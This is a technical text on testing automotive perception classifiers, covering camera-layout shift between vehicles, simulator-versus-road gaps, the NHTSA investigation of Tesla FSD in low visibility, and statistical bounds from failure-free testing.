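Two cars on real roads never record exactly the same traffic, so a difference in score may come from the scenes rather than the sensor layout. A simulator can remove this problem. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, by a team from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, introduces CamShift, a data set in which two sets of six virtual cameras record the same scenes simultaneously. One set is positioned as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact, with all cameras 50 cm lower, the front and rear cameras 90 cm closer together, and the left and right cameras 20 cm closer together. The lenses are identical and both sets sit on the same simulated vehicle, so the experiment tests the effect of camera position but not of different windscreens or bodywork.

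The team trained six object detectors that locate road users in three dimensions. The table gives their mAP on the subcompact's images. The last column shows the results of trying to recover the lost accuracy by converting the SUV's images to the subcompact's viewpoint.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Loss in points | Trained on converted SUV images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 43.1 |
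| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 | 52.1 |

The detectors' scores fell by 18.5 points on average when they were trained on the SUV and tested on the subcompact. They fell slightly more in the other direction, and the average over both was 19.6 points. Neither layout was therefore better for training, and the detectors had adapted to whichever one they were trained on.

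The second column is needed to interpret the third. Detectors trained and tested on the SUV scored 3.4 points higher on average than those trained and tested on the subcompact, probably because low cameras have more of their view blocked. StreamPETR scored 57.5 on the SUV, so comparing its 17.3 with that figure would give a loss of 40.2 points. Of that loss, 4.8 points arise because the subcompact is harder even for detectors trained on it.

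Choosing a detector by its score on the development vehicle would also have been a mistake. With both detectors trained on SUV data, StreamPETR beat DETR3D by almost 6 points on the SUV but trailed it by more than 12 points on the subcompact.

### Why camera position matters

A camera's height affects how a network judges distance. On a flat road, the point where another car touches the ground appears f × H ÷ z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, H the camera's height and z the distance to the car. With f = 1,000 and H = 1.5 metres, a car 20 metres away touches the road 75 pixels below the horizon. A network trained only at this height can learn the shortcut

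z = 1,500 ÷ (pixels below the horizon)

If the camera is only 1 metre above the road, the same car appears 50 pixels below the horizon, and the shortcut gives a distance of 30 metres. The network overestimates the distance, which could make the vehicle brake too late.

*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in the same direction in a simulator, but much smaller, presumably because networks also use other cues. One detector placed cars an average of 0.53 metres too far away when the camera was 0.70 metres lower than in training, and 0.63 metres too near when it was 0.76 metres higher. Its score fell from 53.8 percent at the training height to 9.5 percent at the lower height and 7.2 percent at the higher one. Detectors trained at those two heights scored 71.0 and 62.3 percent, respectively.

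A detection counts toward these scores only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70 percent in three dimensions. When the required overlap was 50 percent, the scores fell from 76.5 to about 41 percent at both heights. A height change that rules out one use of the detector may therefore be tolerable for another, so the guarantee in the safety case has to include the required position accuracy.

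Kumar and colleagues improved the detector by averaging its learned distance with one calculated from the camera's known height, arguing that the two err in opposite directions. Their proof for the calculated distance omits a term that would cancel the error exactly, so geometry alone doesn't explain the opposite errors they measured. The network may be misplacing the point where the car touches the road. Averaging brought the mean distance error below 0.1 metres, but the scores rose only to 19.5 and 27.3 percent, since large errors in opposite directions can still average to nearly zero.

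The Mercedes-Benz team explains the differences between its six detectors by how they turn images into positions. BEVFormer starts with a fixed grid of places around the car and uses the known camera positions to calculate where to look in the images for each place. This calculation handles much of the adjustment to a new camera, so the network doesn't have to learn that part. BEVDet instead starts with the images, estimates how far away the contents of each part are, and projects them onto a grid. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR start with a set of candidate objects and repeatedly adjust their positions, and the team believes these learned adjustments overfit to the training layout. PETR also adds position information to the image features, which seems to make the overfitting worse.

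This account fits the results, but the team didn't test it by changing one component at a time. BEVFormer's advantage also seems limited to some kinds of change. In *BEVHeight++* (2023), small random rotations of the camera lowered BEVFormer's accuracy on vehicles from 50.73 to 16.35 percent. A safety case shouldn't rely on the architecture to handle an untested camera angle or lens.

Calibration data, which describe each camera's position and angle, can cause errors. For *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2023), Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues trained a network on real recordings to mark vehicles on a map seen from above, then tested it in a simulator. Its score, the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, was 17.0 percent at the original viewpoint and 0.3 percent with the camera 80 cm higher. When the researchers gave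 the network the old calibration values, which were now incorrect, the score returned to 17.0 percent. Most of the loss had therefore come from unfamiliar calibration values rather than unfamiliar images. When they tilted the camera, using the old values recovered only part of the loss. Engineers who find a large loss on a new vehicle should therefore check which input causes it before they collect new images.

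A lower detection score doesn't necessarily mean more danger on the road. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports how changed viewpoints affect systems that plan a car's path from camera images. One system's collision rate rose from 0.22 to 0.88 percent when its cameras were tilted by 10 degrees, but stayed at 0.22 percent when they were lowered by 70 cm. A planner that used no images had a rate of 0.19 percent under every condition. This collision rate is therefore a poor measure of whether perception still works, since a planner that can't see other road users did at least as well as one with cameras.

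### A distance between camera layouts

A manufacturer with dozens of vehicle variants can't test every combination of training and target vehicle. In the Porsche-led study *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict from the cameras' specifications which transfers from one layout to another will be hardest. They simulated the same scenes with 14 camera layouts on SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a heavy truck. Nine layouts are distinct designs. The other five each make one change to the first layout: a different camera position, angle or field of view, fewer cameras, or more cameras.

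To compare layouts A and B, they first calculate a cost for pairing camera i of A with camera j of B:

Cᵢⱼ = λₜ × distance between them + λᵣ × difference in angle + λ_f × difference in field of view

They pair the cameras so that the total cost is as low as possible. The distance between the layouts is then

D(A, B) = α × (mean cost of the pairs) + (1 − α) × |N_A − N_B| ÷ max(N_A, N_B)

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of cameras. The second term penalises a difference in number. Bader and colleagues didn't derive the weights λ and α from theory. They fitted them, separately for each detector, to the losses measured between the versions of the first layout, along with a factor K that turns the distance into a predicted loss, K × D.

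They then tested the fitted formula on layouts they hadn't used for fitting. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and measured loss, which is 1 if both put the layouts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR, but only 0.10 for Fast-BEV.

Fast-BEV's result may reflect a failed fit more than an unpredictable detector. Its three λ weights and K are all exactly 1.000, and its α is exactly 0.900, which suggests that the fitting procedure never moved from its starting values. When Bader and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59, and the others stayed between 0.68 and 0.74.

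The terms have different units, so their weights aren't directly comparable. Bader and colleagues nonetheless conclude from λₜ being the largest weight that camera position matters most. Removing the position term hardly changed the correlation for BEVDet or BEVFusion, whereas removing the field-of-view term lowered it by about 0.4 for both. Position dominated only for PETR. All three models failed almost completely with an unfamiliar field of view.

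All four detectors were weak even on the layouts they had trained on. Their average mAP was 16.3 percent for BEVFusion, 15.5 for BEVDet, 14.9 for PETR and 9.0 for Fast-BEV, compared with 42 to 63 percent in CamShift. One likely reason is that the benchmark has 80 scenes for training and validation, whereas CamShift has 850. Detectors that miss or misplace most objects may respond to a new layout differently from a detector good enough to sell.

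### Whether the distance can justify skipping a vehicle

To leave a vehicle untested, a team would need an upper bound on the classifier's loss on that vehicle. A rank correlation doesn't provide one, just as the correlation between artificial and real corruptions didn't. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the classifier could do much worse on an untested vehicle than on a tested one that looks close to it.

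CamShift allows a rough check of the predicted losses. If the change in camera spacing is split evenly between front and rear, each camera moves by about 0.68 metres between the two layouts. With Bader and colleagues' weights, the formula predicts that BEVDet loses 26 percent of its score and PETR 44 percent. The measured losses from SUV to subcompact, calculated the same way, were 33 and 68 percent. The formula correctly predicts that PETR loses more but underestimates both losses. This isn't a strict test, because the detectors' settings and training data differed between the studies. However, a manufacturer would also have to apply weights from old vehicles to a new one.

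The distance also omits anything that isn't in the camera specifications, such as lens distortion, the windscreen and the camera's colour processing, so a distance of zero would mean only that the two cars have the same camera geometry. Bader and colleagues measure loss relative to the score on the training vehicle, so a target that is harder for every detector looks like a poor match.

The formula is more useful for choosing what to test. A team can rank its variants by distance from the training vehicles, test the most distant ones first, and add a few close ones to check the ranking. If a close variant does badly, the distance measure leaves out something that affects performance. A tyre-noise or road-grip classifier would need its own measure, built from properties such as wheel-housing shape or torque distribution and fitted to losses measured on several vehicles.

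### Lidar and real recordings

The problem also affects lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which one track tested object detectors on unfamiliar lidar placements. Teams couldn't retrain for each placement. The organisers' baseline reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 60.5 percent, and the winner reached 78.4 percent. This shows that better training helps, but the results don't include scores on familiar placements, so we can't tell how much loss remains.

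The ranking used mAP alone. The winning detector misjudged objects' speed by 2.6 metres per second on average, slightly more than the baseline, while the runner-up was off by 0.6. The runner-up might be safer in a car that has to predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds.

Tests on real recordings also show large losses, but the causes are harder to separate. In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained BEVDepth, a camera-based detector, on the public driving dataset nuScenes and tested it on a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. It scored 4.0 percent mean average precision (mAP), compared with 55.2 percent for the same detector trained on Waymo's data. The two datasets differ in cameras, locations and traffic.

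To repair the loss, they gave the detector information about each camera's geometry and trained it on artificial views from many camera positions, without using any Waymo data. The score rose to 38.1 percent, recovering 34 of the 51 lost points, so the cameras probably account for most of the loss. Focal length was especially important. A lens with twice the focal length makes a car appear twice as wide and high, so a network that isn't given the focal length will underestimate the car's distance. The remaining 17 points could come from the cameras, the places or the traffic.

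In the same study, a small version of BEVFormer trained on nuScenes scored 5.4 percent on Waymo. Its robustness in CamShift, where both vehicles had identical lenses, evidently didn't extend to the larger change from nuScenes to Waymo.

A real counterpart to CamShift would need two complete sets of cameras recording the same drive from different heights, and the Mercedes-Benz team found no such public data set. A manufacturer could make one by fitting both sets to a test car. Making a comparable data set for the tyre-noise classifier would be harder, because the wheel housing and tyres help produce the sound. Its developers would have to drive different cars over the same wet road in quick succession and repeat the runs, so that changes in the water film aren't mistaken for differences between cars.

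### Options for a manufacturer

Retraining for each vehicle usually gives the best performance on that vehicle, as the second column of the CamShift table shows. It requires labelled recordings from every variant and produces a new classifier each time. Test results for the old classifier don't automatically apply to the new one, even if both use the same software and training method.

Some methods adapt a classifier using unlabelled recordings from the new vehicle. The classifier labels the recordings, then trains on the labels it is most confident about. RoboSense used a harder version of this task, moving detectors from cars to drones and four-legged robots, and Kong and colleagues warn that wrong labels can make the adaptation collapse. If a new tyre makes the classifier confidently label wet roads "dry", training on those labels could reinforce this dangerous error, and only correctly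 labelled data would reveal it.

Training one classifier on data from many vehicles avoids maintaining dozens of versions, but the evidence that it works on new sensor layouts is mixed. Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on data from six layouts, using the same total amount as for a single layout. On three unfamiliar layouts, it scored 38, 71 and 48 percent below detectors trained on those layouts. This was better than the average for training on a single layout, but no better than training on the best single layout. More data from each layout might have helped. Klinghoffer and colleagues had more success training on a mixture of four viewpoints, three of them artificial. Their network scored 17.8 percent on viewpoints outside the mixture, slightly above the original network's 17.0 percent on the viewpoint it was trained on.

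Variety in camera layouts may help only if the network is also given information about each layout's geometry. When Kuang and colleagues added artificial camera positions without this information, the score on Waymo stayed at 4.1 percent.

Converting existing data to the new vehicle's viewpoint avoids having to record and label new data. The Mercedes-Benz team trained a separate model of each recorded scene, checked that it could reproduce the original images, and then rendered the scene from the subcompact's camera positions. The existing labels still applied because the objects hadn't moved. Detectors trained on the converted images lost 7.8 points on average instead of 18.5. Each scene took about 1.5 hours to model, so the 700 training scenes would need more than 1,000 hours of computing.

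StreamPETR gained 27.5 points from the conversion but BEVDet gained only 0.1, apparently because flaws in the rendering replaced the viewpoint mismatch with another mismatch. When the team trained BEVDet on SUV images re-rendered from the same viewpoint, it scored 24.6 percent on the original images, compared with 44.2 percent when trained on the originals. Klinghoffer and colleagues, who used a different conversion method, got their best results by converting 25 to 50 percent of the training images and leaving the rest unchanged. A team that converts its data should therefore run the same control without changing the viewpoint, and test the final classifier on real recordings from the new vehicle.

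The last option is to restrict the approval to the configurations that the team has tested. This is the easiest option to defend if the car can enforce it, for instance by comparing its variant code and camera calibration with an approved list before it activates the function. Enforcement is harder when other people install the sensors. Pineiro Monteagudo found in a doctoral thesis that cameras in the commercial vehicle fleets served by Verizon Connect are mounted in more varied positions than those in standard data sets. Tyres pose a similar difficulty because owners replace them and the car may not be able to identify the new ones. The manufacturer therefore has to test the classifier with the tyres that owners are likely to buy.

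## Moving from simulator and test track to the road

Even with the right vehicle and tyres, a test can mislead engineers because the simulator or track differs from the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes two kinds of error. A simulator that is more benign than reality gives engineers false confidence, because failures that would occur on the road never appear. A simulator can also raise false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults the real car doesn't have. False confidence is worse for a safety case, but the same simulator can produce both errors.

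### What each environment controls

| Environment | What engineers control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | The exact input, identical for every software version | Any effect of the software on what happens next, and conditions nobody recorded |
| Full simulation | Everything, including dangerous situations | Whatever the models of sensors, surfaces and vehicles omit |
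| Hardware in the loop: a real computer or sensor receives simulated input | The input to the real part | Effects of the parts that are still simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop: a real car moves through virtual surroundings | Traffic and obstacles | Real sensor input, unless engineers mix it in |
| Test track | Surface, water, speed and manoeuvres | The variety of real roads, traffic and owners |
| Public road | Route and time of day, but little else | Rare events, unless the team drives very far, and exact repetition |

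Replaying recordings is often adequate for testing a plain classifier, such as one for tyre noise, because its output has little immediate effect on the next sound it receives. Replay is less suitable for software that steers. In a recording, the car follows the path its driver chose, so a steering error doesn't move it towards the kerb and change the next image. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different inputs caused failures in replayed and live tests.

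The specialists Song and colleagues interviewed combine these environments and often go back to an earlier one when the software changes. One explained that simulation can be enough for some functions but can't expose hardware faults or delays. The environments' names are also imprecise, since two "vehicle in the loop" tests can differ in which parts are real. A safety case should therefore state, for each test, whether the road, other road users, sensors, positioning, vehicle motion and computer were real or simulated.

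### Validating a simulator for one stated use

Song and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a simulator good enough for testing a car's path planning may be useless for testing its perception. The claim "the simulator is valid" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use and conditions, just like the claim "the classifier is safe". A usable version might be that, on asphalt with 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres of water, at 60 to 120 km/h, the simulator reproduces at least 90 percent of the cases in which the classifier wrongly outputs "dry".

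To test this claim, the engineers drive a set of cases on a track, measure the actual water depth and speed, and rebuild each case in the simulator. The set must include cases in which the real classifier fails, because otherwise the engineers can't tell whether the simulator reproduces failures. The engineers also need to keep these cases separate from the recordings they used to tune the simulator.

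Developers then run the same classifier, with the same processing software, on both versions of each case, and repeat the runs. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a test track linked to a virtual copy of it. The platform's developers can't synchronise the real car with the simulation frame by frame, so they repeat runs from the same starting conditions. They have shown that the parts work together, but have not yet measured how closely the simulation matches reality.

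Repeating real drives also shows how much agreement to expect from the simulator. If two drives under the same conditions give different results in 5 percent of cases, we should not expect the simulator to agree with a single drive in more than 95 percent of cases.

Finally, the engineers compare the inputs, the classifier's outputs and its errors, using limits they set beforehand. Most studies compare less than this. In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 of the 235 studies directly compared simulation with reality, but only 61 combined different kinds of measure, such as image quality and driving behaviour, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Even if a simulated camera image resembles a real one, passing a test in the simulator may not predict passing it on the road. Until engineers have compared results from the two, a safety case based only on simulation,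 such as the one for the pedestrian-braking system SMIRK, supports a claim only about the simulator.

### When the averages agree but the failures differ

Suppose a team tests a tyre-noise classifier on 200 matched wet-road cases, half at low speed and half at high speed. The table counts the cases in which it makes the dangerous error of outputting "dry".

| | Wrong only in the simulator | Wrong only in the real car | Wrong in both | Right in both |
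|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 8 | 0 | 1 | 91 |
| High speed | 0 | 8 | 1 | 91 |
| All cases | 8 | 8 | 2 | 182 |

The classifier makes 10 errors in the simulator and 10 in the real car, an error rate of 5 percent in each. But the simulator reproduces only 2 of the 10 real failures. At high speed, the error rate is 1 percent in the simulator and 9 percent in the real car. A team that relied on the simulator might therefore restrict the classifier to high speeds, where it is most dangerous.

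The averages agree only because the team tested equal numbers of cases at each speed. If 80 percent of wet-road driving is at high speed, the simulator predicts an error rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 percent, while the real rate is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 percent.

The two tests reach the same verdict in 184 of 200 cases, or 92 percent, which sounds reassuring. But two unrelated tests that were each wrong 5 percent of the time would agree by chance in

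0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 percent of cases

The share of real failures that the simulator reproduces is more informative. Here it is 20 percent, but with only ten real failures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. To support the claim that the simulator reproduces at least 90 percent of real failures, a team would need at least 29 independent real failures, all reproduced by the simulator.

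*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) uses the same four-way count. The researchers recreated 53 simulated car interiors in a real vehicle, using real objects and a doll for the baby. They gave both versions to a system that identifies what is in the car, and its verdicts agreed for 89 percent of the features they compared. They conclude that simulation is a reliable proxy for early testing. That may be right, but two unrelated tests that were each correct 94 percent of the time would agree that often by chance. The counts of failures in simulation only, in the real vehicle only and in both are therefore better evidence than the agreement rate.

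### The same software in a simulator and on a small car

In 2023, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared lane-keeping software in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) also looked for the causes of the differences in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran two driving systems on a small indoor car and in a simulated copy of it. One is a neural network that steers directly from camera images and was trained on nearly 180,000 real samples. The other locates obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. Both do more than classify, but the experiment shows how perception errors can appear or disappear when a system moves between environments.

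The team used an easy and a hard obstacle layout in the room where it had recorded the training data, and a third track in a room new to the network. It tested the network in the simulator, on the ordinary real car, and on the real car with either fully simulated sensor data or mixed data, in which virtual objects appear in real images or depth measurements. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

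| System and track | Real car | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
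| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

In total, the real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29. The rates are fairly close, but the two cars never both failed with the same system on the same track. For the camera network, the simulator wrongly predicted failure on the hard layout and success in the new room.

With so few runs, chance would produce a split as uneven as 4 failures against 0 about 8 percent of the time, even if the depth-sensor system were equally reliable in both environments. But a further test supports the result. When the team gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in the simulator and in reality. The real-world failures therefore came from perception. Obstacles appeared late in the real sensor data, whereas the simulator supplied ideal data.

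The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. It travelled 30 percent further with the same throttle commands. Its left turns were 45 percent too tight and its right turns 14 percent too tight. Using the real car with simulated images removed nearly all of these motion errors, but the camera network still failed every run on the hard layout. A team that improved only the simulator's model of the car's motion would therefore have missed the cause of the failures.

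Mixed data reproduced the real failure counts on every track, partly because most of each image came from the real camera in the real room. The method is useful for adding obstacles that would be dangerous or expensive to set up, but it can't show how the network would perform in a room where nobody has driven the car. The researchers caution that their car was small, their tracks simple and their simulator not fully photorealistic. They expect similar problems in full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not to the same degree.

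Another comparison, *R-CARLA* (2025), used racing software on small physical vehicles. Simulating the whole chain, including the sensors, reduced the difference in lap time between simulation and reality by 69 to 92 percent on three tracks. The researchers take this as evidence that the simulated sensor data are realistic. But a lap time covers a whole circuit, so it can match even if the car makes mistakes in different corners in simulation than in reality.

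### Similar images, different evidence

A network can give the same output for a real image and its simulated counterpart while relying on different parts of each. For example, it may get the steering angle from the lane markings in the real image and from a flaw in the sky in the simulated one, so the simulator would seem accurate until the sky changed.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measured such differences. For each image, their algorithm searches for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels it has to alter most form a map, M, of the evidence that the network relies on. They average each map over a coarse grid and calculate

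D = mean over all grid cells p of (M_real(p) − M_simulated(p))²

A large D means that the network relied on different parts of the two images. The study used 96 real street images, ten image generators and three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Of the 2,880 comparisons, 426 (15 percent) ranked well for appearance and matching output but badly for matching evidence. The ranks are relative to the other comparisons, so 15 percent isn't an estimate of how often simulators mislead engineers.

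The look of the generated images was also a poor guide to whether the network's outputs on them would match its outputs on real images. Safaei and colleagues classed one generator as a failure because its images were so distorted. Yet the drivable areas that the network marked in that generator's images agreed best with those it marked in the real ones, with an average overlap score of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. The generator whose images were closest to their intended targets scored only 0.38.

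The evidence maps aren't reliable enough to serve as a pass criterion. When Safaei and colleagues used a second method to make the maps, the generators ranked differently for two of the three networks. Training generators to match the evidence maps brought no significant improvement. A team can still use the maps to choose which simulated passes to repeat on a real road.

### Differences that are easy to miss

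Compression can alter the input before it reaches the classifier. In the small-car experiment, real camera images travelled to a workstation over Wi-Fi as JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail, while the simulator generated its images on the workstation. A team can test the effect of this difference by passing simulated images through the same compression as real ones. Cropping, resizing and colour conversion need the same check, since a new version of a software library may perform them slightly differently.

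Timing is another difference. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving software on the workstation in every environment, which made their comparison fair but didn't test a vehicle's onboard computer. Their camera delivered an image every 50 milliseconds, and the software needed about 15 to 20 milliseconds to process it. If a slower computer needed 60 milliseconds, unprocessed images would queue up, and after 100 images the software would be one second behind. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. If the software skipped images instead, it would miss short events. The 2026 survey found only two studies that modelled the timing of computing hardware.

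A network may also produce different outputs once engineers have converted it for the vehicle's computer, as one of Song and colleagues' interviewees reported. To save memory and time, engineers often reduce the network's numbers from 32 bits to 8, which leaves only 256 possible values for each. The tyre-noise classifier described earlier outputs "not dry" only if its margin m is above zero. If the 256 values start at −8 and cover a range of 16, they are 0.0625 apart. For a wet-road sound with m = 0.02, the margin is then rounded to 0, and the classifier outputs "dry". In a real network, rounding can affect every layer, so small errors may add up.

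Overall accuracy can hide this effect too, so engineers should run the development version and the vehicle version on the same raw recordings and compare them label by label. They should explain every new false "dry", even if overall accuracy is unchanged.

Professional test drivers can also make a system look better than it is. They may brake and corner more predictably than customers do. They also know the system's weaknesses and may take over before an error has consequences, so the log shows an intervention rather than a failure. The team should treat each takeover as a possible failure and reconstruct what would have happened without it.

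Test cars are often cleaner and better maintained than customers' cars, and may carry extra equipment. An interviewee in Song and colleagues' study described fitting test vehicles with cameras, signal recorders and positioning devices. For a tyre-noise classifier, even a cable in the wheel housing might change the sound. Some drives in unmodified, unwashed cars with worn tyres would show whether these differences matter.

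### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

An investigation in the US shows how hard it can be to establish, after a system fails, whether its manufacturer had tested it in those conditions. In October 2024, the road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. It both detects and classifies objects, and a separate function is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

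NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the regulator had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, including the fatal one. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or didn't alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

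Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed the warning function as part of that change. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes that some crashes may be missing from the count, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

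NHTSA then moved the investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and still describes the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver as alleged. The documents show that crashes occurred in these conditions and that NHTSA found late or missing warnings, but not that removing the radar caused the crashes or that Tesla had never tested FSD in glare, fog or dust.

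In July 2026 NHTSA was still trying to find out what Tesla had tested. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks for any validation in poor visibility done before and after the change to cameras alone, how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which software and firmware versions each crashed car was running. Tesla may not have tested these conditions, or may have tested only milder versions. It may also have known of the weakness and relied on the warning and the driver to deal with it.

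Each explanation would call for a different correction to a safety case. If the tests left out some conditions, the case would need new tests that include them. If the tests were too mild, it would need tests across a wider range of severity. If the case relied on the driver, it would need evidence that warnings come early enough for people to react. NHTSA notes that the drivers may not have known that conditions were beyond what the system could handle.

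The nine crashes don't give a failure rate either, because that would require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions. The letter asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but these figures wouldn't show how much of the driving was in fog or low sun.

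## From test results to a failure rate in the field

To compare a classifier with its acceptance criterion, a team needs the classifier's failure rate in the field, but tests only produce counts, such as no failures in 5,000 recordings. Statistical formulas can turn such a count into an upper bound on the failure rate under the test conditions. The team must then argue that the bound also holds in the field. After a distribution shift, the bound is still correct for the mix of conditions in the tests, but it may not hold for the different mix that customers' cars meet.

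### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of inputs. If n tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, a team needs so many tests that a classifier this bad would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3 ÷ p when p is small. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 inputs therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. Each test has to be a fresh random draw from the conditions of use.

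The bound also depends on how many test inputs can reveal the error. The tyre-noise classifier's dangerous error is to output "dry" on a wet road, so only samples from wet roads can reveal it. If a tenth of 30,000 random samples come from wet roads, 3,000 samples test for this error, and the bound on its rate on wet roads is 1 in 1,000.

A good classifier can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. A team can instead allow some failures, using a sample-size formula from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. With about 260,000 tests, this classifier would have a 90 percent chance of passing, and one with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have a 5 percent chance. The team must fix the number of tests and permitted failures beforehand, because the stated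 confidence no longer applies if it keeps testing until the result looks good.

Small tests provide little evidence about rare errors. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) compared two networks that estimate people's ages. The network with the lower average error also did better in zero-failure testing, but only in the larger tests, with 600 or 1,550 samples of the critical class. This may be because the other network made more of the very large, rare errors.

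### Earlier evidence and doubts about independence

A team rarely starts from nothing, and Bayesian methods let it count what it already knows. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a cautious version. The assessor states only those beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then calculates the lowest confidence compatible with them. After n tests without failure, this is

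confidence = a(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where b is the highest acceptable failure rate, ε a stricter target that the developers aimed for, and a the assessor's initial confidence that they reached it. Let b be 1 in 10,000 and ε 1 in 100,000. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident needs about 8,300 tests to reach 95 percent confidence in b, while one who starts at 50 percent needs about 32,700. Earlier evidence can thus replace many tests. But if it came from a different car, the initial confidence depends on the very robustness claim that the team is trying to support.

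Consecutive tests on the road are seldom independent. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much confidence in a limit of 1 failure in 100 is guaranteed when an assessor isn't certain of independence. As tests without failure accumulated, the guaranteed confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero, because a long run of successes can come from a long stretch of easy conditions. For example, a classifier that fails whenever it rains could produce millions of correct outputs during a month on a dry motorway.

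They also found that the log needs to record whether each error was a false alarm or a miss, because combining the two can make the calculated confidence too high. Their results apply only while the software and the environment stay the same.

### Counting vehicles instead of images

The same formula shows how little a few test vehicles prove about a whole range. Suppose a manufacturer picks five models at random from a large range, and the classifier meets its limit on all of them. The share of failing models that this result can't rule out is

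1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

Up to 45 percent of car models could therefore fail, whether each test car supplied a hundred images or a million. To lower this limit to 10 percent, the classifier has to pass on 29 randomly chosen models, and to lower it to 5 percent, it has to pass on 59.

A small product range helps less than one might expect. If the manufacturer sells only 20 models and five pass, 8 of the 20 could still fail.

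Manufacturers don't usually choose test cars at random. They use whichever cars are available or, more sensibly, the ones that differ most from the training vehicles. Deliberately testing difficult cars can give better evidence than testing random ones, but the formula then doesn't apply. The safety case needs an engineering argument that the untested models are no harder for the classifier than the tested ones.

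### Reweighting old tests to a new mix

The overall failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in use. The profile supplies the frequencies P(i) in the formula for the robustness claim. A team might estimate it from fleet records, weather statistics and tyre sales. With a profile for the field, the team can recalculate the results of old tests.

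Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.1 percent on tyre A and 2 percent on tyre B, and the team ran 900 tests on A and 100 on B. In the field, half the cars have tyre A and half have tyre B.

- In the tests, the error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 percent.
- In the field, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05 percent.

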